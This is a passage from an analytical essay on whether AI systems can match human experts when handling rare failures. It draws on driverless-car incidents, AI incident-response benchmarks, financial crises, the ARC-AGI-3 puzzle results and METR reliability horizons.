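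Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, and surveys of American bus drivers suggest this happens tens of millions of times a year. A fair comparison with driverless cars would need the number of stopped buses each group encountered.

School buses stop every school day, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this failure. The failure also weakens the simplest argument for pooled experience, because a fleet can install a correction in every car within weeks, but an incomplete correction leaves the same fault in all of them.

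Closed roads caused a similar problem. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, mentions a June 2026 recall for a software defect that let Waymo's cars enter areas closed for roadworks. It also says California barred the company from the state's freeways in November, after cars had driven into closed sections. Waymo's crash comparison leaves out anything that happened on those freeways because it covers only surface streets.

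The worst known response to an unfamiliar combination of events involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise later changed the software to keep cars still after such a crash. According to Teoh and colleagues, the crash helped to shut down the company's driverless programme.

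Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible, and the engineers had presumably tested it many times. It was dangerous here only because a woman was under the car. A human driver who had seen her fall would have had a strong reason not to move. But people don't always behave well after a collision either, and the driver who hit her first left the scene.

Fast reactions can still help in an unusual event. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who came out from behind a parked vehicle near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and estimated with its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo has an interest in that estimate, and federal investigators were examining the crash. But the cars get constant practice at braking for pedestrians,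 so one would expect them to do well here.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, the same rule human drivers in California follow. But a car would sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm its interpretation of the scene before it crossed.

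Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. However, so many confirmation requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and brought the cars back to its depots in stages. Afterwards it said it would give the cars information about area-wide power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and would improve its emergency plans.

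The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, and requesting confirmation had worked well during smaller power cuts. Only the number of cars requesting it at the same time was new. Human drivers faced the same lights without needing anyone's approval to proceed, but nobody appears to have measured how well they did, so there is no human baseline for the cars' 7,000 crossings.

### Stopping and asking a person

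Unlike an airliner, a driverless car can usually stop if its software can't work out what to do. A safe stop is a substitute for expertise, because the car only has to recognise that something is wrong and find a reasonable place to wait. A person can then work out how to handle the situation.

Waymo says that in some challenging or uncommon situations, its cars contact a remote human agent, who provides information about the surroundings. The company says this assistance has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found that the programme follows industry best practice. Because the crash figures cover cars that have this human help, they don't show how the software would handle rare situations by itself.

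In the years Teoh and colleagues studied, federal crash reports used one category for both people who control a car remotely and people who only advise it, so the data are little help in separating the two. Cruise filed its driverless crashes under that category, while Waymo reported no operator.

Even one stopped car can cause problems. Jang found that 65% of driverless cars in same-direction sideswipes were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven cars. This fits the idea that driverless cars often respond to difficulty by stopping, though some may have been picking up passengers. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which somebody hits a stopped Waymo car, but not those in which a driver swerves around one and hits a third vehicle, because nothing touched the Waymo car. A stopped car can also block a fire engine. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases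 of driverless cars getting in its way in 2023.

The larger weakness is that a stop is safe only while other traffic can get past and somebody is free to help, and these conditions can quickly fail. In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, each request takes a minute to answer, and 40 people are on duty. About 17 of them will be busy at any moment, so cars rarely wait long.

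Now suppose that a power cut makes every car send a request after every five minutes of driving. The 40 people can answer 40 requests a minute, so they need 25 minutes to get through all 1,000 cars. Each car drives for 5 minutes out of every 25 and waits for the other 20. At any moment about 800 cars are stopped, many of them at junctions, where they delay everyone else.

The company could hire more people, but it would be paying staff who had nothing to do on most days. It could also make the cars request human help less often, as Waymo decided to do after the power cut. More cars would then keep moving, but they would occasionally proceed without help through a junction where a person would have noticed a fallen power line.

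Driverless cars that run the same software are much more likely to hesitate together than human drivers, who rarely all get confused at the same moment and for the same reason. An earthquake could put out the traffic lights, block the roads and cut the phone connection to the remote staff within a minute. If the cars then stopped, they would be in the way of ambulances, and nobody could advise them.

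### Tests on deliberately rare scenes

Road records contain few strange scenes, so researchers create them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving competencies they checked. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also uncovered dangerous scenarios that nobody had known were a problem for it.

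This independent test has a human baseline, but its result can't be applied to Waymo, whose cars have a long record of driving in public. It does show that "driverless cars" is too broad a category for a single verdict, because a system may have the hardware and software to drive without a person and still be very far from matching a human driver.

Waymo has tested its software on rare events by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is more impressive because the other driver had to respond to someone else's mistake.

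The choice of crashes favours the software, though. Human drivers had failed in every one, so people could not have scored above zero. The test leaves out scenes that people handled easily but where the software might have failed. Finding those would mean starting with cases that people handled well, such as the junctions that human drivers crossed during the San Francisco power cut while driverless cars waited for an answer.

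## Computer outages and financial crises, where past failures get repaired

The argument that AI will lag behind human experts depends heavily on the repair effect. Engineers remove the causes of past computer outages, so the record of those outages is a biased guide to future ones. Something similar happens with financial crises, where the people being regulated also react to the repairs.

### How repairs change what fails next

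Software companies reward engineers for this kind of repair. Palcuie recalls early career advice that nobody gets promoted for fixing incidents, and he says senior engineers get noticed for building something that prevents a whole class of them.

The chance that the invented company's next incident would be of a new kind was 24%, based on its log. If its engineers removed 90% of the risk from every kind they had already seen, then of every 100 incidents the company would otherwise have had, the 24 new ones would still happen, but the other 76 would fall to about 8. That would leave about 32 incidents, three quarters of them of a new kind. A system that had learned only the repairs in the log would then fail on most incidents, even though it had got no worse and the company was much better off.

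The effect is probably strongest for the worst outages, because companies repair those most thoroughly. Minor faults that nobody has time to fix can recur for years.

Systems also change for other reasons. Google's engineers report that organisations hope AI coding assistants will make programmers up to four times as productive, and warn that human reviewers can't keep up with that much new code. More changes mean more new faults, and growth has a similar effect. Hochstein's *Life comes at you fast*, on Surfing Complexity, describes GitHub, which stores code for other companies, struggling with customers who use it in ways its designers hadn't foreseen, while urgent repairs take engineers away from long-term ones. Hochstein doesn't expect AI to improve reliability.

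Repairs can cause outages. Hochstein has conjectured that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either an attempt to fix something minor or a component meant to improve reliability. If he is right, it is fairly predictable where the next big outage will start, even though its details will be new.

### How often outages repeat

Data on repeat incidents are scarce. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which 36.2% of incidents with a troubleshooting guide had occurred at least twice. Engineers are more likely to write a guide for a problem they expect to see again, so the share among all incidents is probably lower. The figure shows that repairs often fail or never happen, but because it doesn't separate disasters from small faults, we can't tell from it how often the worst outages repeat.

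Responses seem to repeat more often than causes, so a familiar response can work on a serious incident even when its cause is new. Huang and colleagues also cite a study of 152 high-severity incidents, where engineers used the kind of procedure found in such guides to limit the damage in over 90% of cases.

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five large cloud services. In one Google incident, in April 2022, Gmail delayed messages around the world because engineers had changed a setting that affected how it handled traffic. In another, in July 2022, a change to the software that spreads requests across servers prevented customers from attaching files to support requests for five and a half hours. The faults were in different places, but engineers fixed both by undoing the change. A responder who knew to look for recent changes and reverse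 them could have helped with either incident without having seen it before.

Overload during recovery is another common pattern, and it can follow very different faults. According to Google's public report on its June 2025 cloud outage, a faulty policy entry crashed a service that checks incoming requests. When the service restarted in one large region, its copies all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. In October 2025, an error in Amazon's automated address records made one of its main databases unreachable. After engineers restored it, a backlog of work overwhelmed the system that manages Amazon's virtual servers.

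These patterns are some evidence that engineers can learn about new outages from old ones. But the patterns are easier to recognise afterwards, and "overload" is a broad label. An engineer who expects a recovery to cause an overload still has to work out which component will fail and how to reduce the load on it.

### How an AI responder investigates

An AI responder usually starts with an alert. It reads logs and measurements, forms a hypothesis, runs a query to check it, and repeats this until it can propose a cause and perhaps a repair. Palcuie describes an example from New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 began returning errors to customers. He had already written a file explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's servers, and the company had another describing its main databases. He asked Claude to investigate.

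Claude queried the last hour of errors and traced them to image-processing code that had been live for weeks. It read three of the failed requests and noticed that one had exactly 22 images. It searched the logs and found about 200 accounts that had all started sending exactly 22 images that night. In another search, it found that somebody had created about 4,000 accounts at nine a minute, and that most of them had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud and that the errors were a side effect.

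Palcuie says he would have reported a bug in the image code and stopped there. Nobody had told Claude to look for fraud, and each query depended on what the previous one had found, so Claude did more than match symptoms to a known fix. But this is one success, which an employee of the company that makes Claude chose for a talk.

In his other main example, Claude repeatedly misdiagnosed a problem with Anthropic's servers. The servers save some of their work on each conversation so that they don't have to repeat it. When they lose this saved work, they must redo it, so the volume of requests appears to double just as errors begin. Whenever Palcuie showed Claude a graph of such an incident, it said that demand had risen and that the company needed more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He could add a note about this pattern, but he expects Claude to mistake correlation for causation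 in other situations.

Palcuie says incidents like this happen quite often, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain why Claude kept misreading the graph. He admits that people also struggle to separate cause from correlation, and that engineers readily blame the latest software release. In his March 2026 talk, he says Claude doesn't fix Anthropic's incidents by itself, although it may one day.

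### Scores on recorded faults

Benchmarks for root cause analysis test whether an agent can identify the fault behind a failure from the evidence. The best-known, OpenRCA, has 335 cases from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. Agents search logs, measurements and records of how requests moved between services, then name the faulty component and, where relevant, the type of fault and when it began. The best system in the original tests solved 11.34% of the cases.

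Scores have risen a great deal since then. Huang and colleagues tested newer models in three ways: inside RCA-Agent, which OpenRCA's creators designed for this task, inside a general coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code, and inside the same coding agent with OpsHarness, software that lets it learn from earlier cases. The table averages each model's percentage of correct answers over the three systems:

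| Model | RCA-Agent | General coding agent | Coding agent with OpsHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8 | 44.9 | 58.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.8 | 46.1 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 28.0 | 20.2 | 40.2 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with 11.34%, because Huang and colleagues tested only the most recent fifth of the cases, about 67. The telecom scores are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests the telecom test had just 11 cases. Huang and colleagues also left out the most expensive models, so the table probably understates what the best systems can do.

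The coding agents often lacked knowledge of the particular system. In one telecom case, an agent blamed a network-error counter because it had jumped the most, but that counter was always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor, whose reading had changed less in absolute terms but had risen from almost zero. An engineer who had worked there for a year would probably have known to ignore the counter.

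Older statistical methods have a more basic shortage of data. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares simple language-model agents with more elaborate diagnostic programs on about 90 cases. One statistical program uses measurements to try to learn which components affect which others, but many cases include only about 15 readings from before the fault. The program missed the cause entirely in 71 of 89 cases. A language model already has general knowledge of how databases and servers affect each other, so it can do better with the same few readings.

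In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested both how agents investigate and what they conclude. The researchers deliberately caused 754 failures of 57 types in two demonstration systems, an online shop with 11 services and a train-ticket site with 41. For each failure, they saved the answers to the queries an engineer might run, so every agent could investigate the same incident in its own order. They also listed the facts that would establish the cause and allowed for different ways of finding them.

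An answer counted as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. Of eleven models, GLM-5.1 scored highest on the shop, at 78%, and GPT-5 scored highest on the ticket site, at 68%. The averages across all eleven were 59% on the shop and 49% on the ticket site. Connecting GLM-5.1 to Codex and allowing it more queries raised its score on the shop to 86%.

In 33.1% of cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket site, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence for it. In one case, an agent correctly blamed slow responses on a deliberate delay in the code but never opened it. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such investigations by three models and found that in 73 the agent had stopped as soon as it saw a revealing error message. In another 22 it had guessed from ambiguous evidence. In the other 5 it had established the cause in a valid way that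 the benchmark didn't count.

Some faults were too hard for nearly every model. On the ticket site, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy faults and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The best model solved 29% of the hard ones. These were slowdowns, such as network delays, in which every component can look healthy while the symptoms spread through many services. Slow networks are common, so these faults were hard because the evidence was hidden, not because they were rare.

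Agents can also name the right component while misunderstanding how it caused the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer version of OpenRCA in which 76% of agents correctly identified a faulty service, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from it to the symptoms. In the paper's own study of 5,000 investigations, accuracy fell as the chain of causes got longer, which suggests that agents may do poorly on failures like Bluesky's.

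Models score much lower on CloudIR-Bench. Tran and colleagues gave models only a short description of each incident's symptoms, with the cause removed, and asked for the cause and a repair. When they checked a sample of answers by hand, 26.4% of the causes and 25.9% of the repairs were right, and most of the correct answers lacked detail. The three models in this check, including GPT-4.1, are well behind the current best.

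The task may also be impossible in many cases. Someone who knows only that customers can't attach files has no way to tell that a setting in the traffic software is responsible. An engineer would look at the logs, but these models had none. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how much diagnosis depends on such information than of how well an AI responder would do in a real outage.

### Learning from earlier cases

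OpsHarness is designed to give an agent the local knowledge of an experienced engineer. After each diagnosis, an engineer tells the system whether it was right and what the actual cause was. OpsHarness compares successful and failed investigations and drafts new notes, such as a warning that one measurement is unreliable under load. It keeps a note only if the note improves accuracy or reduces cost on the cases it came from, without worsening results on a separate set of past cases.

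Huang and colleagues tested four models on 12 successive batches of cases. By the last batch, the agents that learned were right 83% of the time on average, compared with 43% for agents that didn't. Agents that learned without the check on separate cases scored only 33%, so bad lessons made them less accurate than agents with no lessons. One agent that had missed several network faults started giving more weight to network readings, and then blamed the network for processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly.

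OpsHarness also ran at a large cloud company, where it once ranked the true cause of a failure, a database fault, third on its list. When the same failure returned the next day, the agent ranked the cause first and finished in under two minutes. This is a clear example of learning from a single case, but the lesson was useful so soon only because the fault came back. If engineers had removed the fault completely, the agent would have learned how to diagnose a failure that no longer happened.

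Most of the remaining benchmark errors involved kinds of fault that were new to OpsHarness, which supports the argument for a lag, at least for this sort of learning. The other errors were in cases with very tangled evidence. Over 75% of a sample of these cases were also too hard for human operators to diagnose.

Past cases don't always help, even when the fault is familiar. Wang and colleagues gave three models records of similar incidents that had been successfully investigated. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the shop but fell from 58% to 56% on the ticket site. Some of the records may have described incidents with similar symptoms but different causes.

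A direct test of the repair effect would remove every example of certain fault types from an agent's experience and then evaluate the agent on those types. None of the benchmarks described here does this. Wang and colleagues put half the cases of each fault type in the agent's experience and the other half in the test. Huang and colleagues split cases by date, which is realistic but lets the same fault type appear in both the experience and the test. Cloud-OpsBench also gives agents a list of possible fault types, so every correct answer is one its designers had anticipated.

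Lu and colleagues come closer by testing on different systems. They identified common mistakes in agents' investigations, such as ignoring or misreading evidence, and built safeguards against them. The safeguards raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks, so habits of careful investigation seem to transfer from one system to another, much as the written diagnostic procedure helped with diseases it wasn't developed on. The results don't show whether these habits would be enough for an unfamiliar kind of fault.

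### When the advice is wrong

Most companies still let a person decide what to do with an AI diagnosis, so its effect on that person matters as much as its accuracy. Palcuie says a new member of his team would immediately accept Claude's explanation that the servers lacked capacity. An engineer who remembered earlier incidents would check the saved work first. This fits the finding Reed presented that bad AI advice hurts responders' performance much more than good advice helps it.

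Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied the same problem in medicine. They tested whether 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses would recognise an approaching emergency when using several kinds of AI assistance to assess ten past patients. The assistance improved their performance when the AI was most accurate and worsened it when the AI was most misleading. Most participants were students, so experienced nurses might be harder to mislead.

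The Cloud-OpsBench results suggest that engineers could limit the harm by following a diagnosis only when the agent has collected all the required evidence. On the shop, GPT-5 was right in 68% of all cases. Its published scores imply that it was right about 90% of the time when it had collected all that evidence and about 54% when it hadn't. Using the invented figures from earlier, where good advice saves ten minutes and bad advice wastes thirty, following every diagnosis would lose about 280 minutes per 100 incidents, while following only the fully supported ones would save about 230. In a real outage nobody has a list of the required evidence, so the engineer would have to judge whether the agent had checked enough.

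Hochstein is also concerned about fixation, in which responders settle on one explanation and stop considering others. Wang and colleagues saw this in agents that examined one abnormal component and looked no further. Huang and colleagues describe the same mistake in an experienced engineer, who blamed a database because its number of active sessions had dropped from 391 to 52. Half an hour later, coworkers reported that repairing the database hadn't helped, and the cause turned out to be an overloaded processor elsewhere. Someone who joins late can often break a fixation by asking a naive question, but this may work less well if everyone who joins has first read the same AI summary.

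He is also concerned about coordination. Several people work on a large outage at once, and each needs to know what the others have tried and what they are about to change. In the benchmarks, an agent investigates a saved incident alone and stops when it has named a cause. It doesn't have to explain itself to an engineer or notice that someone else has just restarted the database.

### Why financial crises are harder to learn from

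In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2022), the economists Jon Danielsson, Robert Macrae and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will be good at routine financial tasks, such as managing one bank's risks, but much worse at keeping the whole financial system stable.

Part of their argument is that crises are rare. Danielsson has estimated that a typical OECD country has one about every 43 years on average. At that rate the OECD's 38 members would together have almost one a year, but many of them had the same crisis in 2008, so their pooled record contains far fewer independent examples.

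Financial crises also differ in their details, partly because regulators fix the weaknesses that the last crisis exposed. Bad mortgage loans were central to the 2008 crisis, and regulators then made banks hold more capital against risky assets. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had put much of its money into government-backed bonds. These carried almost no risk of default, but they lost value when interest rates rose. An AI system that had learned to look for bad loans could easily have missed the danger.

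The argument's most distinctive point is that people react to the controls. A bank that knows what a regulator measures can move its risks elsewhere, whereas a hurricane doesn't change course in response to a forecast. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. An AI regulator would face this problem from the start, because its training data would come from a period when nobody was trying to get around it. It would also have to watch the entire system, since a single loophole is enough for someone trying to evade it.

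Automated systems can also react to each other. By October 1987, many large American investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of limiting losses by selling stock futures as prices fell. This made sense for one investor, but when many did it together, their selling pushed prices down and triggered more selling, and US shares lost more than a fifth of their value on October 19. Danielsson and colleagues worry that AI systems built on similar data would likewise all sell at the same moment.

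Crises may resemble each other more than this suggests. In *This Time Is Different* (2009), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff examined financial crises in 66 countries over eight centuries and found that booms built on debt had repeatedly ended the same way. In research at the Bank of England, Kristina Bluwstein and colleagues trained machine-learning models on data from 17 countries between 1870 and 2016. Most of the models predicted crises better than a standard statistical method, and rapid growth in lending was among the most useful warning signs. So a system can learn something from even a small number of crises. But warning that a country is at risk over the next year or two is much easier than deciding over a weekend which bank to rescue.

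Human officials also have few examples to learn from, and many never manage a crisis. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve in 2008, got much of his preparation from reading about the Great Depression as an academic. A language model can read the same histories, but it is less clear that it could persuade rival banks to accept a deal or know which promises the public would believe.

Goodhart's observation was originally about policies that people made, so it doesn't by itself favour human regulators. Regulators may have some advantage if they are harder to predict, since a bank could test its plans against a copy of a known AI system but not against a central banker. But officials may be too slow. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and a run driven by automated systems could be even faster.

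Simulation could supply more examples, as it does for driverless cars. But the simulated banks and investors would have to react to a rescue, or a rumour of one, as real ones do, and most of the evidence about those reactions comes from the same few crises.

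## Whether AI can improvise on problems it has not seen

When neither past cases nor a simulator covers a failure, the responder has to work out a new response. The argument that AI will keep lagging behind human experts rests on the assumption that people can do this and machines can't. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, has given a detailed reason for thinking so.

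### Cummings's four levels

Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, sorts the behaviour a task requires into four levels. Uncertainty increases from each level to the next. She extended a three-level scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983, and her examples come from driving:

1. Skill is automatic after practice, like keeping a car between lane lines.
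2. Rule-based behaviour means picking the right stored procedure, such as stopping at a stop sign.
3. Knowledge-based behaviour uses a mental model to fill gaps, as when a driver works out that the sign half hidden by leaves is a stop sign.
4. Expertise is judgment in situations that no rule settles, such as a junction where several traffic signs contradict each other.

The ordering grew out of work on how to divide jobs between people and computers. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) wrote that engineers had recognised this problem for more than 60 years but had not made much progress on it.

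Cummings argues that machine learning does well at the skill level if the sensors are reliable, but gets weaker as uncertainty grows. She says this is because these systems reason only from the bottom up. They build a picture of the world from sensor data, and need tens of thousands of images to learn what a tiger looks like. People also reason from the top down, using what they expect to see. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers where the rest of it runs. Engineers can collect more pictures of snowy roads, but that fixes only one gap at a time. She concluded that the systems had no sense of causality and would be unable to make even simple alternative plans for the foreseeable future.

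One of her examples is a driverless shuttle that collided with a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver was backing up slowly and expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have. The shuttle had no rule for this. It also could not drive in reverse, so better reasoning alone would not have got it out of the way.

Cummings wrote about the systems of 2021, and most of her examples involve computer vision. Later cases don't fully fit her ordering. Waymo's cars broke a plain rule about school buses, while Claude traced a fault to a fraud that nobody had asked it to look for, a task closer to her knowledge level. The slow-network faults that nearly every AI agent failed on fit her argument better, because the evidence was hidden and uncertainty was high.

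Her ordering also describes what a task requires, not how well people do it. She expects experts to rely on judgment and intuition when uncertainty is highest. But Kahneman and Klein said intuition deserves trust only after long practice with clear feedback, which nobody gets with a rare failure.

### Reasoning from manuals and physics

The opposing view is that a model trained on manuals, accident reports and physics textbooks can handle a failure without having seen examples of it. If an airliner lost its hydraulics, as United 232 did, the model could use textbook facts about thrust to plan how to steer with the engines. It would need to recall the relevant facts, combine them correctly, test the plan with small changes, and revise it when the plane didn't respond as predicted.

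Famous emergencies can't test whether a model can improvise. Any large language model has probably trained on accounts of United 232 and the Hudson landing, so it might only be recalling them when it gives a good answer. A fair test needs problems that nobody has written about.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding such tests in 2019 through its SAIL-ON programme. Researchers took tasks that an agent could already do, such as playing Monopoly or balancing a pole on a cart, and changed something without warning. They measured whether the agent noticed and how well it recovered. In *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (2023), Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues described an agent that compared what happened to the pole with what its model of the physics predicted. If the two differed too much, it searched for a change to the model that would explain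 the difference. It adapted very quickly, but only to a certain class of changes.

In SAIL-ON, as in an emergency, the agent began with a routine that worked and had to discover that it no longer did. The airline pilots in Casner's simulator had trouble with this too. Later tests often leave out this step.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The best-known current test on unfamiliar problems is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use some or all of five keys, an undo button and cell selection. Nobody tells the player what these actions do or how to win. The first level is easy and shows roughly how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

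The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check for overlap within the set, they looked for a single program that could solve two of the games. If that program was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. Developers can see 25 of the games, while another 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

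This design makes it hard to succeed from memory, but it also makes manuals and textbooks of little use. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests whether a model can combine and revise ideas about a new situation, but not whether it can pick out the one relevant fact from everything it has read about aircraft.

Humans solve all the games in the sense that somebody solved each one, but a typical person would not have solved them all. The foundation tested about ten members of the public per game and kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 6 of 12 solved another. The participants weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles, so the human baseline is ordinary people, not experts.

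The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a typical person who completed the level:

level score = (person's actions / AI's actions)²

An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for that level, and one that takes fewer gets a small bonus. Later levels count for more. An AI can therefore complete some levels inefficiently and still have a very low total, and a total of 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games.

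### From 0.50% to 62.7%, or 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. By July 24, the record was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that sends the model each new picture of the game and passes back the action it chooses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses older material when the record gets long.

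The choice of harness makes a very large difference to ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder explains that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the official harness because it lost its reasoning after each action. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

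The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing models from different companies because every model is tested the same way. The adapter result is probably closer to what a hospital or power station would get, since it would have no reason to buy a system that did not retain its own reasoning. The gap between the two results suggests that much of the earlier failure came from poor memory during the game, and that the model could reason about unfamiliar mechanisms once it could keep track of them.

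In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, because an AI might solve a new game but need far more exploration. Astra wrote itself compact notes about where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next.

Astra also built tools in a separate setup that let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth compared Astra's predictions with what it saw. At least in a small world with fixed rules, this is hard to reconcile with Cummings's view that machine learning has no sense of cause and effect.

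### What ARC Prize claims

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize agrees that Astra can efficiently figure out how an unfamiliar game works and reach its goal without instructions. However, it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

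It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. The private games were new to Astra as far as anyone knows, but games of this type had been public for months, and in principle a developer could generate millions of similar ones and train on them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two previous tests. One clue was that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour for each number in a puzzle without being told the code. This is a reason for caution, though it isn't evidence about Astra. Practice with thousands of games might make a model better at learning new games in general, but that skill may not carry over to a chemical plant.

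The foundation saw a clear case of such narrow skill when it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

The paper also argued, before Astra came out, that AI reasoning works well only in fields where the model already has plenty of knowledge, whereas human reasoning has no such limit. Astra's results count against the claim about AI, because the games require almost no specialised knowledge. The claim about humans seems too generous, since Dodge could improvise an escape fire because he knew how grass burns.

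Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether people and models solve the games in the same way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a collection of recordings of people thinking aloud as they play. The recordings are meant to help researchers compare how people and language models form ideas about a game and correct their mistakes.

### Unusual tools and simulated patients

Improvisers often have to use an object for something it wasn't made for. For the 2024 paper *MacGyver*, Yufei Tian and colleagues wrote more than 1,600 everyday problems that require this and gave them to people and language models. People did well on problems in familiar settings but struggled when they lacked specialised knowledge. The models tried a wider range of problems, but often proposed actions that were physically impossible.

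A year later, Cheng Qian and colleagues published *EscapeBench*, in which language models play escape-room games and have to find odd uses for the objects they collect. Without hints, the models got through only 15% of a game on average.

Models have improved so much since then that neither result is a good guide to current ability. Astra's home-made programs suggest that current models can at least improvise tools out of software. But the kind of mistake Tian and colleagues found may still matter, because an impossible plan for plugging a leak might look fine until somebody tries it, while a broken program produces an error message within seconds.

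A medical study comes closer to an emergency. In *AgentClinic* (2024), Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues turned exam questions that language models could answer into simulated consultations, in which the model had to question a patient and order tests to get the information the exam had provided. Accuracy sometimes fell to less than a tenth of what it had been. These were also older models, and the simulated patients waited for each question, so the consultations lacked the time pressure of an emergency. But the drop is a reason to be cautious about results from written cases, such as those in DeepRare's tests.

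### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. The 80% horizon, a stricter measure of reliability, is the length at which the agent is predicted to succeed four times in five.

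An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was only a little over 3 hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, which relayed a summary by the business professor Ethan Mollick. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR (2026) counted only 31 tasks of 8 hours or longer in its set of 228.

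A rough calculation shows what higher reliability would do. METR's curve relates the logarithm of a task's length to the odds of success:

odds of success = (50% horizon / task length)^b

The odds of success are 4 to 1 on tasks that take a person 3 hours, so with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, b is about 0.83. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which the formula gives only for tasks that take a person less than 4 minutes.

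That number is very uncertain. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. It stressed that both corrections could be much larger or zero. Putting both into the formula raises the 99% figure to about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects high-reliability horizons to lengthen at a similar rate to the others, so the gap may be a delay rather than a permanent limit.

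Emergencies need the stricter figure because they usually allow only one attempt. A programmer can run an agent five times, test the results and throw away the bad ones, but a crew with a failing aircraft can't. If each of the programmer's attempts has an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of the five will succeed 97% of the time.

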